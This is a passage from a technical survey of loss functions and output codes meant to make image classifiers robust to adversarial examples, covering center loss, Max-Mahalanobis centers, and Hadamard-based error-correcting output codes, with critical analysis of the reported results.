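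The cat picture from the first section had features $(2, 1)$ and logits 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and truck. Halving the three weight vectors puts the centers at $(0.5, 0)$, $(0, 0.5)$ and $(-0.5, 1)$. The squared distances from the features to these centers are 3.25, 4.25 and 6.25, and the biases are 0.25, 0.25 and 1.25. Subtracting the squared distances from the biases gives −3, −4 and −5. Each result is the original logit minus $\|z\|^2 = 5$, so the probabilities are unchanged.

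If softmax already uses distances, one might expect training to draw features toward the centers. It doesn't, because cross-entropy depends only on differences between logits:

$$-\log p_y = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{j \neq y} e^{s_j - s_y}\Big).$$

In an example with two classes, the weight vectors are $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$, and the centers are $(0.5, 0)$ and $(-0.5, 0)$. The table shows the loss for an image of the first class at four points in feature space.

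| Features | Distance from own center | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0) | 0 | 0.313 |
| (3, 0) | 2.5 | 0.0025 |
| (3, 1000) | about 1,000 | 0.0025 |
| (1000, 0) | 999.5 | practically 0 |

The center has the highest loss of the four. Moving along the second axis does not change the loss, and moving away from the other class always lowers it slightly. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that in real networks, batch normalization, which rescales the values inside the network during training, keeps the features from drifting indefinitely. But the loss still does not encourage the features to form a compact cluster.

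### Center loss and Gaussian mixtures

Researchers in face recognition met this problem before anyone connected it with adversarial examples. A face recognition system has to compare people who were not in its training set, so it cannot rely on a list of known classes and needs features that cluster by person. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *A Discriminative Feature Learning Approach for Deep Face Recognition*, trained a digit classifier with only two features and plotted them. Softmax training separated the digits but left a wide spread within each one. Their remedy was the center loss, which they added to cross-entropy with a weight $\lambda$:

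$$-\log p_y + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|z - c_y\|^2.$$

After each batch, the center $c_y$ moves part of the way toward the average of the features from its class in that batch. With three images of the class in the batch and the usual rate of 0.5, it moves $0.5 \times \tfrac34 = 37.5\%$ of the way. Because the centers move, the network could bring the second term close to zero by mapping every image, and with it every center, to the zero vector. The second term therefore has to be combined with cross-entropy, which keeps the classes apart.

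The center loss raised accuracy from 97.37% to 99.28% on a standard test of whether two photographs show the same person. Wen and colleagues called the resulting features discriminative and made no claim about adversarial examples.

In *Rethinking Feature Distribution for Loss Functions in Image Classification*, Wan, Zhong and colleagues (2018) assume that the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution with a learned mean $\mu_k$ and covariance, and they compute class probabilities with Bayes' rule. Their large-margin Gaussian mixture loss has two terms. The first is the cross-entropy of these probabilities. During training, it multiplies the distance to the true class's mean by $1 + \alpha$, so an image's features must be closer to that mean than to any other by a clear margin. The second is the negative log-likelihood of the features under their own class's Gaussian, with a small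 weight such as 0.1. When every covariance is the identity matrix, this term equals the center loss up to a constant.

The Gaussian mixture loss improved ordinary accuracy, reducing the error of a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10 from 6.43% to 4.96%. It helped much less against attacks. Under the one-step attack FGSM on MNIST, with a bound of 0.3, the error was 81.62% with the Gaussian mixture loss and 84.87% with softmax. At a bound of 0.1, the error was 43.13% with the center loss and about 24% with each of the other two. So compact clusters alone did not keep the labels correct, even against a weak attack.

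Wan and colleagues instead used the likelihood to detect attacked images, since many of these images landed far from every mean. They set the threshold so that the detector missed attacks and flagged clean images at the same rate. That rate was 3.1% for their loss, 10.2% for the center loss and 37.7% for softmax. An attack that aimed for the mean of the second most likely class raised the rate only to 4.3%, but it too took a single step, which is rarely enough to reach a chosen point in feature space. Their follow-up, *Shaping Deep Feature Space towards Gaussian Mixture for Visual Classification* (2020), makes the stronger claim that the symmetric feature space produced by the loss improves robustness itself.

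### Placing the centers before training

Fixing the class centers in advance prevents them from collapsing or drifting together during training. Pang, Du and Zhu (2018), in *Max-Mahalanobis Linear Discriminant Analysis Networks*, asked which fixed positions would be the most robust. They assumed equally common Gaussian classes of unit width, for which the best decision boundary between two classes lies halfway between their means. If the means are a distance $\Delta$ apart, a typical point is about $\Delta/2$ from that boundary. The closest two classes are the least robust, so the best arrangement maximizes the smallest distance between any two centers for a given norm.

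For $K$ class centers of norm $R$, the closest pair is farthest apart when the centers are the vertices of a regular simplex, which is a line segment for two classes, an equilateral triangle for three and a regular tetrahedron for four. The squared length of the centers' sum equals $KR^2$ plus the inner products of all $K(K-1)$ ordered pairs. Since this squared length cannot be negative, the average inner product is at least $-R^2/(K-1)$. The closest pair is farthest apart when every pair has exactly this value, which makes all the distances equal. This arrangement requires features with at least $K - 1$ dimensions.

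The construction fills in one coordinate at a time:

1. Put the first center at distance 1 along the first axis.
2. For each new center, choose its early coordinates so that its inner product with every earlier center is $-1/(K-1)$.
3. Set its next coordinate so that its length is 1, and leave the rest at zero.
4. When all the centers are in place, multiply them by $R$.

With three classes this gives $(1, 0)$, $(-0.5, 0.866)$ and $(-0.5, -0.866)$ before scaling.

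CIFAR-10 has ten classes, and Pang and colleagues gave each center a norm of 10. Each pair of centers has an inner product of $-100/9 \approx -11.1$ and a squared distance of $100 + 100 + 200/9 \approx 222.2$. The centers are therefore 14.9 apart, and an image whose features sit exactly on its center is 7.45 from the nearest boundary. Pang and colleagues chose the norm in 2018 by cross-validation on clean images, not by measuring robustness. A small norm would make the Gaussians overlap, and a very large one would encourage overfitting.

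The 2018 method kept cross-entropy and only replaced the learned class centers with fixed ones. In its first results on CIFAR-10, with a bound of 0.04, the network kept 91.2% accuracy under the iterative attack BIM, compared with 5.5% for softmax. Accuracy fell only to 89.7% when the bound grew fivefold to 0.20, which should have raised doubts about the result. A targeted version of BIM was already much more effective, reducing accuracy to 70.0% at 0.04 and 31.2% at 0.20. Carlini and Wagner's attack, which looks for the smallest successful change, fooled the network on nearly every image, although it needed a change about four times as large as for softmax. In a retest that Pang and colleagues published in 2019, accuracy with the same loss was 9.7% under 50 steps of untargeted PGD at the smaller bound of 8/255, and at most 1% under targeted PGD.

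They explain this by expanding the squared distances in the 2018 loss. Since all the centers have the same norm, the loss reduces to $-\log\big(e^{z \cdot \mu_y} / \sum_j e^{z \cdot \mu_j}\big)$, which is ordinary cross-entropy with a frozen weight matrix. This loss keeps the classes apart but does not gather the features around the centers.

### The Max-Mahalanobis center loss

The 2019 method removes the softmax from training altogether. With the simplex centers $\mu_k$ fixed, the MMC loss is

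$$L_{\text{MMC}} = \tfrac12\|z - \mu_y\|^2.$$

The center loss has the same formula, but here the centers never move. If the network mapped every image to zero, each image would therefore have a loss of 50 when the centers have norm 10. At test time the network assigns each image to the class with the nearest center.

Suppose the centers of two classes are at +10 and −10 on a line, and an image of the first class has a feature of 1. Cross-entropy with frozen weights gives a loss of $2 \times 10^{-9}$, so training barely moves the feature. The MMC loss is 40.5, so training keeps moving the feature toward 10.

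The simplex puts the cat center as far from the dog center as from the truck center. Pang and colleagues grant that this assumes the classes are unrelated, which is doubtful for larger datasets. For CIFAR-100, they suggest twenty widely spaced groups with five centers close together in each, but they did not test this arrangement.

### Sample density

Pang and colleagues make the difference between the losses precise by defining the sample density near a feature point $z$,

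$$\mathrm{SD}(z) = \frac{\Delta N}{\mathrm{Vol}(\Delta B)}.$$

$\Delta B$ is the thin shell of feature space where the loss lies between $c$ and $c + \Delta c$, and $\Delta N$ is the number of training images whose features fall in it. Images are assumed to be spread evenly along such a shell.

Theorem 1 concerns cross-entropy with scores of the form $-\sigma_k\|z - \mu_k\|^2 + B_k$, where a larger $\sigma_k$ means a narrower class. They approximate the loss by keeping only the true class $k$ and the highest-scoring wrong class $j$. If $\sigma_k \neq \sigma_j$, the points with loss $c$ form a sphere with squared radius

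$$\rho^2 = B_{kj} + \frac{\log(e^c - 1)}{\sigma_k - \sigma_j},$$

where $B_{kj}$ does not depend on $c$. The density is then

$$\mathrm{SD}(z) \propto \frac{N_{kj}\, p_{kj}(c)}{\rho^{\,d-1}}.$$

Here $d$ is the number of features, $N_{kj}$ is the number of images of class $k$ with $j$ as the highest wrong class, and $p_{kj}$ is the distribution of their losses. When the true class is the wider of the two, $\rho$ grows without limit as the loss approaches zero, and the density falls toward zero. When the true class is narrower, the loss cannot reach zero.

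Theorem 2 gives the corresponding result for the MMC loss. The shells are now spheres around the true center with squared radius $2c$, and

$$\mathrm{SD}(z) \propto \frac{N_k\, p_k(c)}{c^{(d-1)/2}}.$$

A low loss now corresponds to a small sphere, so the features of well-trained images lie close together. The numerator also counts every image in the class ($N_k$), not only those that share a runner-up class ($N_{kj}$). On ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million images in 1,000 classes, the average $N_k$ is about 1,300, while the average $N_{kj}$ is below two.

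The theorems prove less than they seem to. Ordinary softmax and the 2018 loss give every class the same width, so Theorem 1 does not cover them. Their surfaces of equal loss are roughly flat, and the paper concludes only that nothing controls the density between these surfaces. The Gaussian mixture loss does have unequal widths, but the theorem omits its likelihood term, which pulls features toward the means. So Theorem 1 does not exactly describe any of the losses in the experiments. It also divides by the volume of a whole sphere, although images with runner-up $j$ can occupy only the part where $j$ scores second, so the comparison of two images with 1,300 exaggerates the difference.

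Theorem 2 has a small error in its exponent, which should be $(d-2)/2$ because a shell of fixed $\Delta c$ has a thickness of $\Delta c/\sqrt{2c}$. More important, $p_k(c)$ also changes with $c$. For a Gaussian cluster of unit width, $p_k(c)$ is proportional to $c^{(d-2)/2}e^{-c}$, so the powers of $c$ cancel and the density at the center is finite. The formula therefore does not guarantee dense features. They become dense if training shrinks the cluster, and halving every distance multiplies the density by $2^d$.

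### From dense features to robust inputs

Neither theorem includes an attacker. The link to robustness comes from Schmidt and colleagues (2018), who showed that learning a robust classifier can take far more training images than learning an accurate one. They suggested that datasets such as CIFAR-10 may be too small for robust learning. Pang and colleagues reason that they cannot add images but can pack the features of existing ones more tightly, so that each image has enough neighbors. They present this as an intuition, so it is best read as a conjecture.

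Packing features together does not obviously solve the problem that Schmidt and colleagues described. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training pictures of cats, and moving their features closer together does not add any more. Like using RBF outputs, it also does not limit how far a small change to the pixels can move the features. Training with the MMC loss might make the features less sensitive to such changes, but only experiments can show whether it does.

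### The CIFAR-10 evaluation

Pang and colleagues trained the same 32-layer residual network with each loss and attacked it with PGD, using steps of 2/255 and several random restarts. For the MMC networks, they replaced cross-entropy in the attack with objectives that moved the features away from the true center (untargeted) or toward the center of a chosen wrong class (targeted). The table gives accuracy in percent at a bound of 8/255, without adversarial training.

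| Training loss | Clean | Targeted, 10 steps | Untargeted, 10 steps | Targeted, 50 steps | Untargeted, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax cross-entropy | 92.9 | ≤ 1 | 3.7 | ≤ 1 | 3.6 |
| With center loss | 92.8 | ≤ 1 | 4.4 | ≤ 1 | 4.3 |
| Fixed centers, cross-entropy (2018) | 92.4 | ≤ 1 | 16.5 | ≤ 1 | 9.7 |
| Gaussian mixture | 92.5 | 37.6 | 19.8 | 8.9 | 4.9 |
| MMC, random centers | 92.3 | 43.5 | 29.2 | 20.9 | 18.4 |
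| MMC, simplex centers | 92.7 | 48.7 | 36.0 | 26.6 | 24.8 |

If these figures are right, MMC training lets a network that had almost no robustness correctly classify a quarter of the images under attack, while barely reducing clean accuracy or lengthening training. The paper reports that running the attack for 100 or 200 steps did not lower accuracy further. The advantage also grew with depth, with a 110-layer network keeping 31.4% accuracy under the untargeted 50-step attack. The paper also repeats the comparison on CIFAR-100 and, separately, combines MMC with adversarial training.

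The random centers also have norm 10 but point in random directions, so some pairs are closer together than in the simplex. Accuracy under the untargeted attack drops from 24.8% to 18.4%, which is still well above the accuracy with the other losses. Pang and colleagues conclude that dense features provide most of the gain and good spacing provides the rest. This is reasonable if the attacks were equally strong against every loss, but the attacks on the MMC networks used a different objective from the attacks on the others.

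That objective is also inconsistent, as cross-entropy was for softRmax. Suppose an image's features start at the true center and the attack doubles them. They are now 10 away from the center and the loss is 50, yet the classification is safer than before. The loss at the nearest boundary is only 27.8, so maximizing the MMC loss favors the harmless point.

The results show a sign of this. At a bound of 16/255, accuracy is 13.4% after 50 steps of the targeted attack and 17.5% after 50 steps of the untargeted attack. Any image that succeeds in a targeted attack also succeeds in an untargeted one, so the true accuracy under untargeted attack is at most 13.4%. The same discrepancy appears for softmax and the 2018 loss at 8/255, where the objective was cross-entropy.

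In an appendix, Pang and colleagues identify a better objective for causing a wrong label: the difference between the distances to the true center and to the nearest wrong one. They used this objective, the margin loss, only in the Carlini-Wagner attack, where the average change that fooled the MMC network had a Euclidean length of 0.17, against 0.07 for softmax. Spread evenly over an image's 3,072 pixel values, a change of 0.17 would alter each by less than one brightness level, while the PGD bound allows up to eight levels. The attack's changes are not spread evenly, so the results do not strictly contradict each other, but such a small average change is hard to reconcile with robustness on a quarter of the images. Tramèr and colleagues later circumvented the defense.

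The paper also runs ten iterations of the gradient-free attack SPSA to rule out gradient masking. SPSA's batch size is the number of random estimates it averages at each step.

| SPSA batch size | Accuracy, untargeted | Accuracy, targeted |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 57% | 69% |
| 4,096 | 41% | 52% |
| 8,192 | 37% | 49% |

Pang and colleagues take the fact that accuracy under SPSA approaches the PGD results as the batch grows as evidence that the robustness is real. Ten steps of PGD left accuracy at 36.0% and 48.7%, almost the same as SPSA with the largest batch. Because both attacks followed the same objective, the match shows that the gradients of the MMC loss are accurate, but it doesn't show that following them leads to adversarial examples. The drop from 57% to 37% also shows how much a small batch can overstate robustness, and the paper's main comparison of SPSA results across losses used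 a batch of 128.

The MMC network was more accurate than the softmax network under random disturbances, a test that does not depend on any attack objective. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.05, the MMC network kept 69.3% accuracy and the softmax network 52.0%. With random rotations of up to 30 degrees, the figures were 87.2% and 83.5%. The MMC loss therefore seems to make the network less sensitive to ordinary noise, which is useful but a much weaker benefit than resistance to an attacker.

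### The Gaussian class-conditional simplex loss

Other groups developed losses with the same aim, such as the prototype conformity loss of Mustafa and colleagues (2019). *Gaussian class-conditional simplex loss for accurate, adversarially robust deep classifier training* (Ali, Migliorati and colleagues, 2023) describes a later variant that matches whole distributions instead of pulling each image separately. The network has one output per class, and the target for class $k$ is a Gaussian of unit width centered at 70 on the $k$-th axis. These centers also form a regular simplex, and any two are $70\sqrt2 \approx 99$ apart. The predicted class is the one with the largest output.

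For each class in a training batch, the method computes the mean $m_k$ and covariance $S_k$ of the outputs. The main part of the loss measures how far they are from the target:

$$\|m_k - 70e_k\|^2 + \mathrm{tr}(S_k) - \log|S_k| - K.$$

Here $e_k$ is the unit vector along axis $k$, and $K$ is the number of classes. The expression is zero when the mean and covariance match their targets exactly. A second term penalizes heavy tails, to keep a class from matching the target on average while a few of its images lie far from the center. On CIFAR-100, a batch of 200 has about two images per class. A 100-dimensional covariance matrix estimated from so few images has a determinant of zero, so in practice the method must simplify this formula somehow.

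Ali and colleagues report slightly better clean accuracy than cross-entropy, 96.19% against 95.78% for a large network on CIFAR-10, and very large gains under attack. Under five steps of PGD with bounds of 0.04 or more, their network kept around 85% accuracy while the others did no better than guessing. They express the bound as a fraction of the largest pixel value in the image, so an attacker can change dark images less than the usual bound allows. They do not compare the method with MMC in their tables.

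Five steps is a weak test. The attack also maximized the loss over batches of 100 images, and because the loss is built on batch statistics, some of the perturbation may only distort the shape of a cluster without moving any image across a boundary. The simplex loss had a much smaller advantage against DeepFool, which looks for the nearest boundary. On the same large network, DeepFool needed an average relative change of 0.46 for the simplex loss and 0.27 for cross-entropy.

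The paper's SPSA results support the same conclusion. With 50 iterations, a batch size of 8,192 and a bound of 0.02, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 57.0% for the simplex loss and 20.5% for cross-entropy. The paper counts this as robustness to gradient-free attacks. But SPSA left far lower accuracy than PGD did at twice the bound. Even if the two tests used different networks, this suggests that the five-step PGD attack missed many adversarial examples.

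## The case for error-correcting output codes

Error-correcting output codes use strings of bits as targets instead of class centers. If the strings differ in enough places, the classifier can get several bits wrong and still return the right class. Proponents argue that an attacker must then change many outputs at once rather than one or two.

### One binary task per bit

Engineers add redundant bits to a message so that the receiver can correct transmission errors. In the 1990s, Dietterich and Bakiri applied this idea to classification in *Solving Multiclass Learning Problems via Error-Correcting Output Codes*. They described learning as a channel that transmits the correct class but corrupts it because the training set is finite and the input features are imperfect.

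The table shows their code for four classes, with made-up class names. Each row is a codeword.

| Class | Bit 1 | Bit 2 | Bit 3 | Bit 4 | Bit 5 | Bit 6 | Bit 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dog | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Truck | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Ship | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Each column defines a binary task. Bit 1 separates cats from everything else, and bit 5 separates animals from vehicles. Each column has its own binary classifier, which can be a separate model or one output of a shared network. For a new picture, the seven classifiers' outputs form a string, and the decoder picks the class whose codeword is closest to that string in Hamming distance.

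Any two rows of the table differ in four positions. Suppose the classifiers return 0010111 for a picture of a dog, with bit 3 wrong. That string differs from the dog codeword in one position, from cat and truck in three, and from ship in five, so the decoder still picks dog.

If the closest two codewords differ in $d$ positions and $t$ bits are wrong, the string is $t$ positions from the right codeword and at least $d - t$ from every other. The decoder is therefore certain to be right if $t < d/2$, so the code corrects up to $\lfloor (d-1)/2 \rfloor$ wrong bits. The usual one-hot labels, with a single 1 in the position of the class, have $d = 2$ and correct none.

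With $k$ classes there are $2^{k-1} - 1$ useful columns, since swapping the zeros and ones in a column leaves the task unchanged. Three classes have only the three one-hot columns. Ten classes have 511, and Dietterich and Bakiri give a 15-bit code for the ten digits with $d = 7$, which corrects three errors.

Dietterich and Bakiri wanted to improve ordinary accuracy. On a task of pronouncing English words, decision trees with an error-correcting code got 74.3% of the letters right, compared with 70.0% for a single tree that chose among all the classes. They warned that the method works only if the errors in different bits are fairly independent. Each column of the code matrix defines one bit, and if two columns are similar or nearly opposite, a learning algorithm tends to make the same mistakes on both. A good code therefore needs well-separated columns as well as well-separated rows.

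### Softmax and the code-based decoder

In *Error Correcting Output Codes Improve Probability Estimation and Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Verma and Swami proposed using error-correcting output codes to improve robustness to adversarial examples. NeurIPS accepted the paper that year, and the meta-review described the codes as well known but their use against adversarial examples as new.

Verma and Swami start from the claim that softmax is "certain almost everywhere in logit space". With two classes, softmax gives each class a probability of at least 10% only if the two logits differ by less than $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$. This is true of 21% of the possible pairs if each logit can lie anywhere between −10 and 10, and of 2% if the range is −100 to 100. An attacker who pushes the logits in almost any direction will therefore end up somewhere the classifier is confident.

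Their replacement has one logit per bit. With $s$ for the vector of logits and $C_k$ for the codeword of class $k$, the probability of class $k$ is

$$p_k = \frac{\max(\sigma(s) \cdot C_k,\ 0)}{\sum_i \max(\sigma(s) \cdot C_i,\ 0)}.$$

The function $\sigma$ maps each logit into a fixed range. It is the logistic function $1/(1+e^{-s})$ for codewords of zeros and ones, and the hyperbolic tangent for codewords of −1 and +1. Taking the maximum with zero prevents negative probabilities.

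An example with one-hot labels for cat and dog shows the decoder's effect without a better code. With the logistic function and logits of 6 for cat and −6 for dog, both softmax and the new decoder give cat a probability near 1. If an attacker raises the dog logit to 10, softmax gives dog a probability of 0.98, while the new decoder gives each class about 0.50. Verma and Swami conclude that a confident error with the new decoder requires raising one logit and lowering the other, which leaves the attacker fewer directions to exploit.

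This is only partly right. If the attacker leaves the dog logit at −6 and lowers the cat logit to −10, the logistic decoder also gives dog 0.98, because the logistic function is almost exponential for very negative inputs. The logistic function also preserves the order of the logits, so the label changes to dog at the same point as with softmax, when the dog logit becomes larger than the cat logit. With one-hot labels, the logistic decoder therefore changes the confidence of some errors but doesn't prevent any of them.

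### Hadamard codes and the Plotkin bound

Any protection for the label therefore has to come from longer distances between codewords. Coding theory limits how large these can be. In a column where $m$ of the $M$ classes have a 1, $m(M-m)$ pairs of classes differ, which is at most $M^2/4$. A code with $N$ columns therefore has at most $NM^2/4$ differences to share among $M(M-1)/2$ pairs. The smallest distance can't exceed the average, so

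$$d \le \left\lfloor \frac{N}{2} \cdot \frac{M}{M-1} \right\rfloor.$$

This is the Plotkin bound. For ten classes and 16 bits it gives 8.9, so no code can do better than $d = 8$.

Hadamard codes reach that value. A Hadamard matrix is a square matrix of +1s and −1s in which any two rows differ in exactly half their positions. The simplest way to build one is to start with the rows $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ and double the matrix repeatedly. Each doubling puts copies of the current matrix in three quadrants of a larger square and a copy with all signs reversed in the bottom right. After three doublings the matrix has 16 rows, and Verma and Swami use the first ten as the codewords for CIFAR-10.

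If the network outputs the cat codeword exactly, with every tanh value at +1 or −1, the output's inner product with that codeword is 16. Every other codeword matches the output in eight positions and differs in eight, so its inner product with the output is 0. The decoder therefore gives cat a probability of 1.

Each flipped bit lowers cat's score by 2 and raises another class's score by at most 2. After three flips, cat still scores 10 and no other class scores more than 6. After four, cat scores 8, and if all four flips were in positions where cat and dog differ, dog also scores 8. The limit of three correctable flips agrees with the formula, since $\lfloor (8-1)/2 \rfloor = 3$.

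Confidence falls well before the label changes. After one bit flips, cat scores 14 and every class that differs from cat in that bit scores 2. If there are five such classes, the probability of cat is 14/24, or 0.58. A string far from every codeword therefore suggests that something is wrong. *Adversarial Attack and Disturbance Detection by Hadamard-Coded Output Representations for Object Detection* (2026) uses the code's redundancy to detect errors in object detection and image segmentation.

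### Several networks and the reported results

The outputs of a single network are often wrong at the same time. Gradient attacks exploit this because the loss usually rises fastest in a direction that changes several bits at once. Verma and Swami therefore split the code among four networks that share no parameters, so each network predicts four bits of a 16-bit code. They argue that this gives more diversity than an ordinary ensemble, whose members all learn the same task.

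The table shows their main results on CIFAR-10, in percent. The last column gives the share of random-noise images whose highest class probability was below 0.9.

| Output layer | Networks | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Unsure on noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, one-hot | 1 | 86.4 | 7.0 | 40.4 |
| Logistic decoder, one-hot | 1 | 86.5 | 6.0 | 49.2 |
| Tanh decoder, 16-bit Hadamard | 1 | 86.6 | 9.9 | 70.0 |
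| Logistic decoder, one-hot | 2 | 87.7 | 10.0 | 49.5 |
| Tanh decoder, 16-bit Hadamard | 4 | 88.8 | 51.5 | 99.9 |
| Tanh decoder, 32-bit Hadamard | 4 | 89.1 | 57.4 | 98.9 |
| Tanh decoder, 64-bit Hadamard | 4 | 89.6 | 60.1 | 100 |
| Adversarially trained softmax | 1 | 87.1 | 47.0 | 98.1 |

The adversarially trained network is by Mądry and colleagues. At face value, the 16-bit ensemble is more accurate than that network on both clean and attacked images, with about a twentieth of the parameters and no adversarial examples in training.

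Most of that gain came with the ensemble. In a single network, the 16-bit code raised accuracy under PGD only from 7.0% to 9.9%, while splitting the same code among four networks raised it to 51.5%. An ensemble with one-hot labels reached only 10.0%, so neither the code nor the ensemble was enough alone. However, this was not a controlled comparison, because the one-hot ensemble had two networks instead of four and used a different decoder function. The code alone helped more on MNIST, where accuracy under PGD was 8.2% for softmax, 42.1% for the 16-bit code in one network and 92.9% for the 16-bit ensemble.

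The low confidence on random noise is easier to trust than the accuracy under attack, because measuring it doesn't depend on an optimizer succeeding. Verma and Swami also ran Carlini and Wagner's attack, which left the 16-bit ensemble with 76% accuracy and the adversarially trained network with 8%. That attack normally has no fixed bound on perturbation size, so it should eventually fool any classifier. The 76% accuracy suggests that it often failed to find adversarial examples that existed.

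The argument against gradient masking is that accuracy on MNIST drops sharply near a bound of 0.5, where an attacker can turn every image grey. This shows only that the attack isn't badly broken. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) notes that PGD with a loss made for this defense greatly reduced its robustness, and *Challenging the adversarial robustness of DNNs based on error-correcting output codes* (2020) introduced its own targeted attack.

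### Random noise and chosen errors

When bit errors are random and independent, a longer Hadamard code fails much less often. If each bit has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance of four or more errors in 16 bits, which is more than a 16-bit code is guaranteed to correct, is 0.7%. A 32-bit code has $d = 16$ and corrects up to seven errors. The chance of eight or more is about 0.014%, which is about fifty times lower.

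In *The Reliability Function of Error-Correcting Output Codes with Noisy Binary Classifiers*, Kumoi, Yagi and colleagues (2026) add independent Gaussian noise to the log-odds that each binary classifier outputs. They prove that when all codewords are the same distance apart, the gap between the code's error rate and that of the best possible classifier shrinks exponentially as the distance grows.

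An attacker does not flip bits at random. Verma and Swami acknowledge this in a footnote but consider the analogy useful because of their results. If the attacker can choose which bits to change, four are enough to threaten a 16-bit code, and the 5% figure in the example no longer applies.

A weaker guarantee holds even if bit errors are not independent. Kumoi and colleagues cite it from Allwein and colleagues (2000). A wrong label requires at least $d/2$ wrong bits, so the share of wrong labels is at most $2N/d$ times the average share of wrong bits. This factor is 4 for both a 16-bit Hadamard code with $d = 8$ and a 32-bit one with $d = 16$. A longer Hadamard code therefore offers no better guarantee against the worst pattern of errors, and once an attack makes a quarter of all bits wrong, the bound allows every label to be wrong.

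Kumoi and colleagues also study correlated noise. They find that noise shared by all the binary classifiers is harmless, but noise attached to particular classes limits the benefit of any code. In one of their examples, the effective distance levels off at 10 no matter how long the code is. Their theorem is about random noise, but an adversarial perturbation looks more like the class-level case. If it makes a cat's features resemble a dog's, it pushes every bit that differs between the cat and dog codewords toward the wrong value.

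### Sensitivity to the input

The other premise is that the Jacobian $J$, which contains the gradient of each logit with respect to the input, is about the same size for every code. Verma and Swami approximate the change in the logits caused by a small change $\delta x$ to the image as $\delta s \approx J\,\delta x$. Under this premise, codewords that are farther apart in logit space require a larger change to the image. They say they observed similar sizes on several datasets.

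The directions of these gradients matter a lot, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose every logit is $+a$ or $-a$ and its gradient has length $g$. Changing one codeword into another moves $d$ logits by $2a$ each, a Euclidean distance of $2a\sqrt{d}$. Going from $d = 2$ to $d = 8$ therefore doubles the distance in logit space.

If the $d$ gradients are at right angles to one another, the image must move by $2a\sqrt{d}/g$, so it also has to move twice as far. But if a single change to the pixels pushes all $d$ logits the right way, the image needs to move only $2a/g$, whatever the length of the code. $J$ would then also grow with the square root of the number of bits, so the similar sizes of $J$ that Verma and Swami observed are evidence against complete alignment. However, $J$ describes the network only near a given image, and in a deep network it can change a lot within the attacker's bound.

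The calculation is consistent with the small gain from a 16-bit code in one network, where all the bits depend on the same features. It also explains why Verma and Swami wanted separate networks, although networks trained on the same images can learn similar features even if they share no parameters.

### Choosing the columns

If dependence between bits is the weak point, the columns of the code matter as much as its rows. A Hadamard matrix built by doubling has poor columns when there are only ten classes. Bits 9 to 16 repeat bits 1 to 8 for the first eight classes and differ from them only for the last two. For the first eight classes, the 16-bit code with $d = 8$ is therefore an 8-bit code with $d = 4$, written twice. If the classifiers for the two copies make the same mistakes, the code corrects one error instead of three. The first column is the same for every class, so it distinguishes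 nothing, and Kumoi and colleagues delete it. Verma and Swami left the correlation between columns for future work.

Song, Kang and Tay (2021), in *Error-Correcting Output Codes with Ensemble Diversity for Robust Learning in Neural Networks*, choose rows and columns together. They measure the difference between two columns by the variation of information, which is the uncertainty left about each column's partition of the classes once the other's is known, summed over both directions. It is zero for two identical or exactly opposite columns. In the four-class table, bit 5 separates animals from vehicles and bit 2 separates cats and ships from dogs and trucks. Knowing one bit gives no information about the other, so their distance is 2 bits, the largest possible. Song, Kang and Tay then use simulated annealing, a randomized search, to look for a code with large distances between rows and between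 columns.

Song and colleagues also train the binary classifiers jointly. Thirty classifiers share the first eight residual blocks of a small network, and each has its own ninth and last block. The loss includes a term that rewards uncertainty in every predicted bit. They call it a diversity term and compare it to label smoothing, which trains toward slightly uncertain labels. Their formula puts the best value of a logit at about 10 for the weight they used. At that value, 32-bit arithmetic rounds tanh to exactly 1 and its gradient to 0, so an attack that backpropagates through the decoder could get no usable gradient.

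On CIFAR-10, they report 71.6% accuracy under PGD with a bound of 0.04, compared with 63.1% for Verma and Swami's 16-bit ensemble. Their clean accuracy was lower, at 85.1% compared with 87.5%. Removing the diversity term from a version with ten classifiers reduced its accuracy under PGD from 41.2% to 17.0%.

Another of their experiments shows that the 71.6% accuracy reported at a bound of 0.04 is too high. PGD with 200 steps reduced the same design's accuracy to 59.6% at a smaller bound of 0.03. Every perturbation within 0.03 is also allowed at 0.04, so the true accuracy at 0.04 can't be higher than 59.6%. The 200-step attack was not very strong either, since it left an undefended network with 10.9% accuracy.

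Sharing blocks also conflicts with the argument for separate networks. When Song and colleagues gave every classifier its own parameters, accuracy under PGD fell from 71.6% to 51.1%. They blame overfitting, because clean accuracy also fell, to 79.2%. But if separate networks were the main reason output codes resist attack, we would expect separation to help.

In *Integer Programming-based Error-Correcting Output Code Design for Robust Classification*, Gupta and Amin (2020) use an exact solver to search for the best code. For ten classes, the solver selects up to 20 of the 511 possible columns to maximize the smallest distance between rows. No two selected columns may differ in fewer than three classes, which rules out 11,475 pairs. Gupta and Amin show that one constraint can cover a group of mutually conflicting columns, which reduces the number of constraints to 695. The solver then finds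 a code with $d = 10$ and proves that no code satisfying the constraints has a larger $d$.

Their upper limit on the distance between columns is 17, but two columns for ten classes can differ in at most ten places, so the limit excludes nothing. It allows nearly opposite columns, even though these define almost the same task.

Gupta and Amin train an ordinary, independent network for each column and attack the combined classifier with 30 steps of PGD. The dense code in the table is random.

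| Output layer | Bound 2/255 | Bound 4/255 | Bound 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized code, 20 bits | 24.0% | 19.2% | 16.5% |
| Dense code | 24.2% | 12.8% | 11.6% |
| One network per class | 2.8% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary ten-class network | 15.5% | 2.6% | 0.3% |

An accuracy of 16.5% without adversarial training would be notable, but the way accuracy fell would be odd for real robustness. From 76.3% on clean images, the optimized code's accuracy fell by more than fifty points at the smallest perturbation bound, then by fewer than eight more at a bound four times as large. This would be less surprising if some of the images had almost no gradient for PGD to follow.

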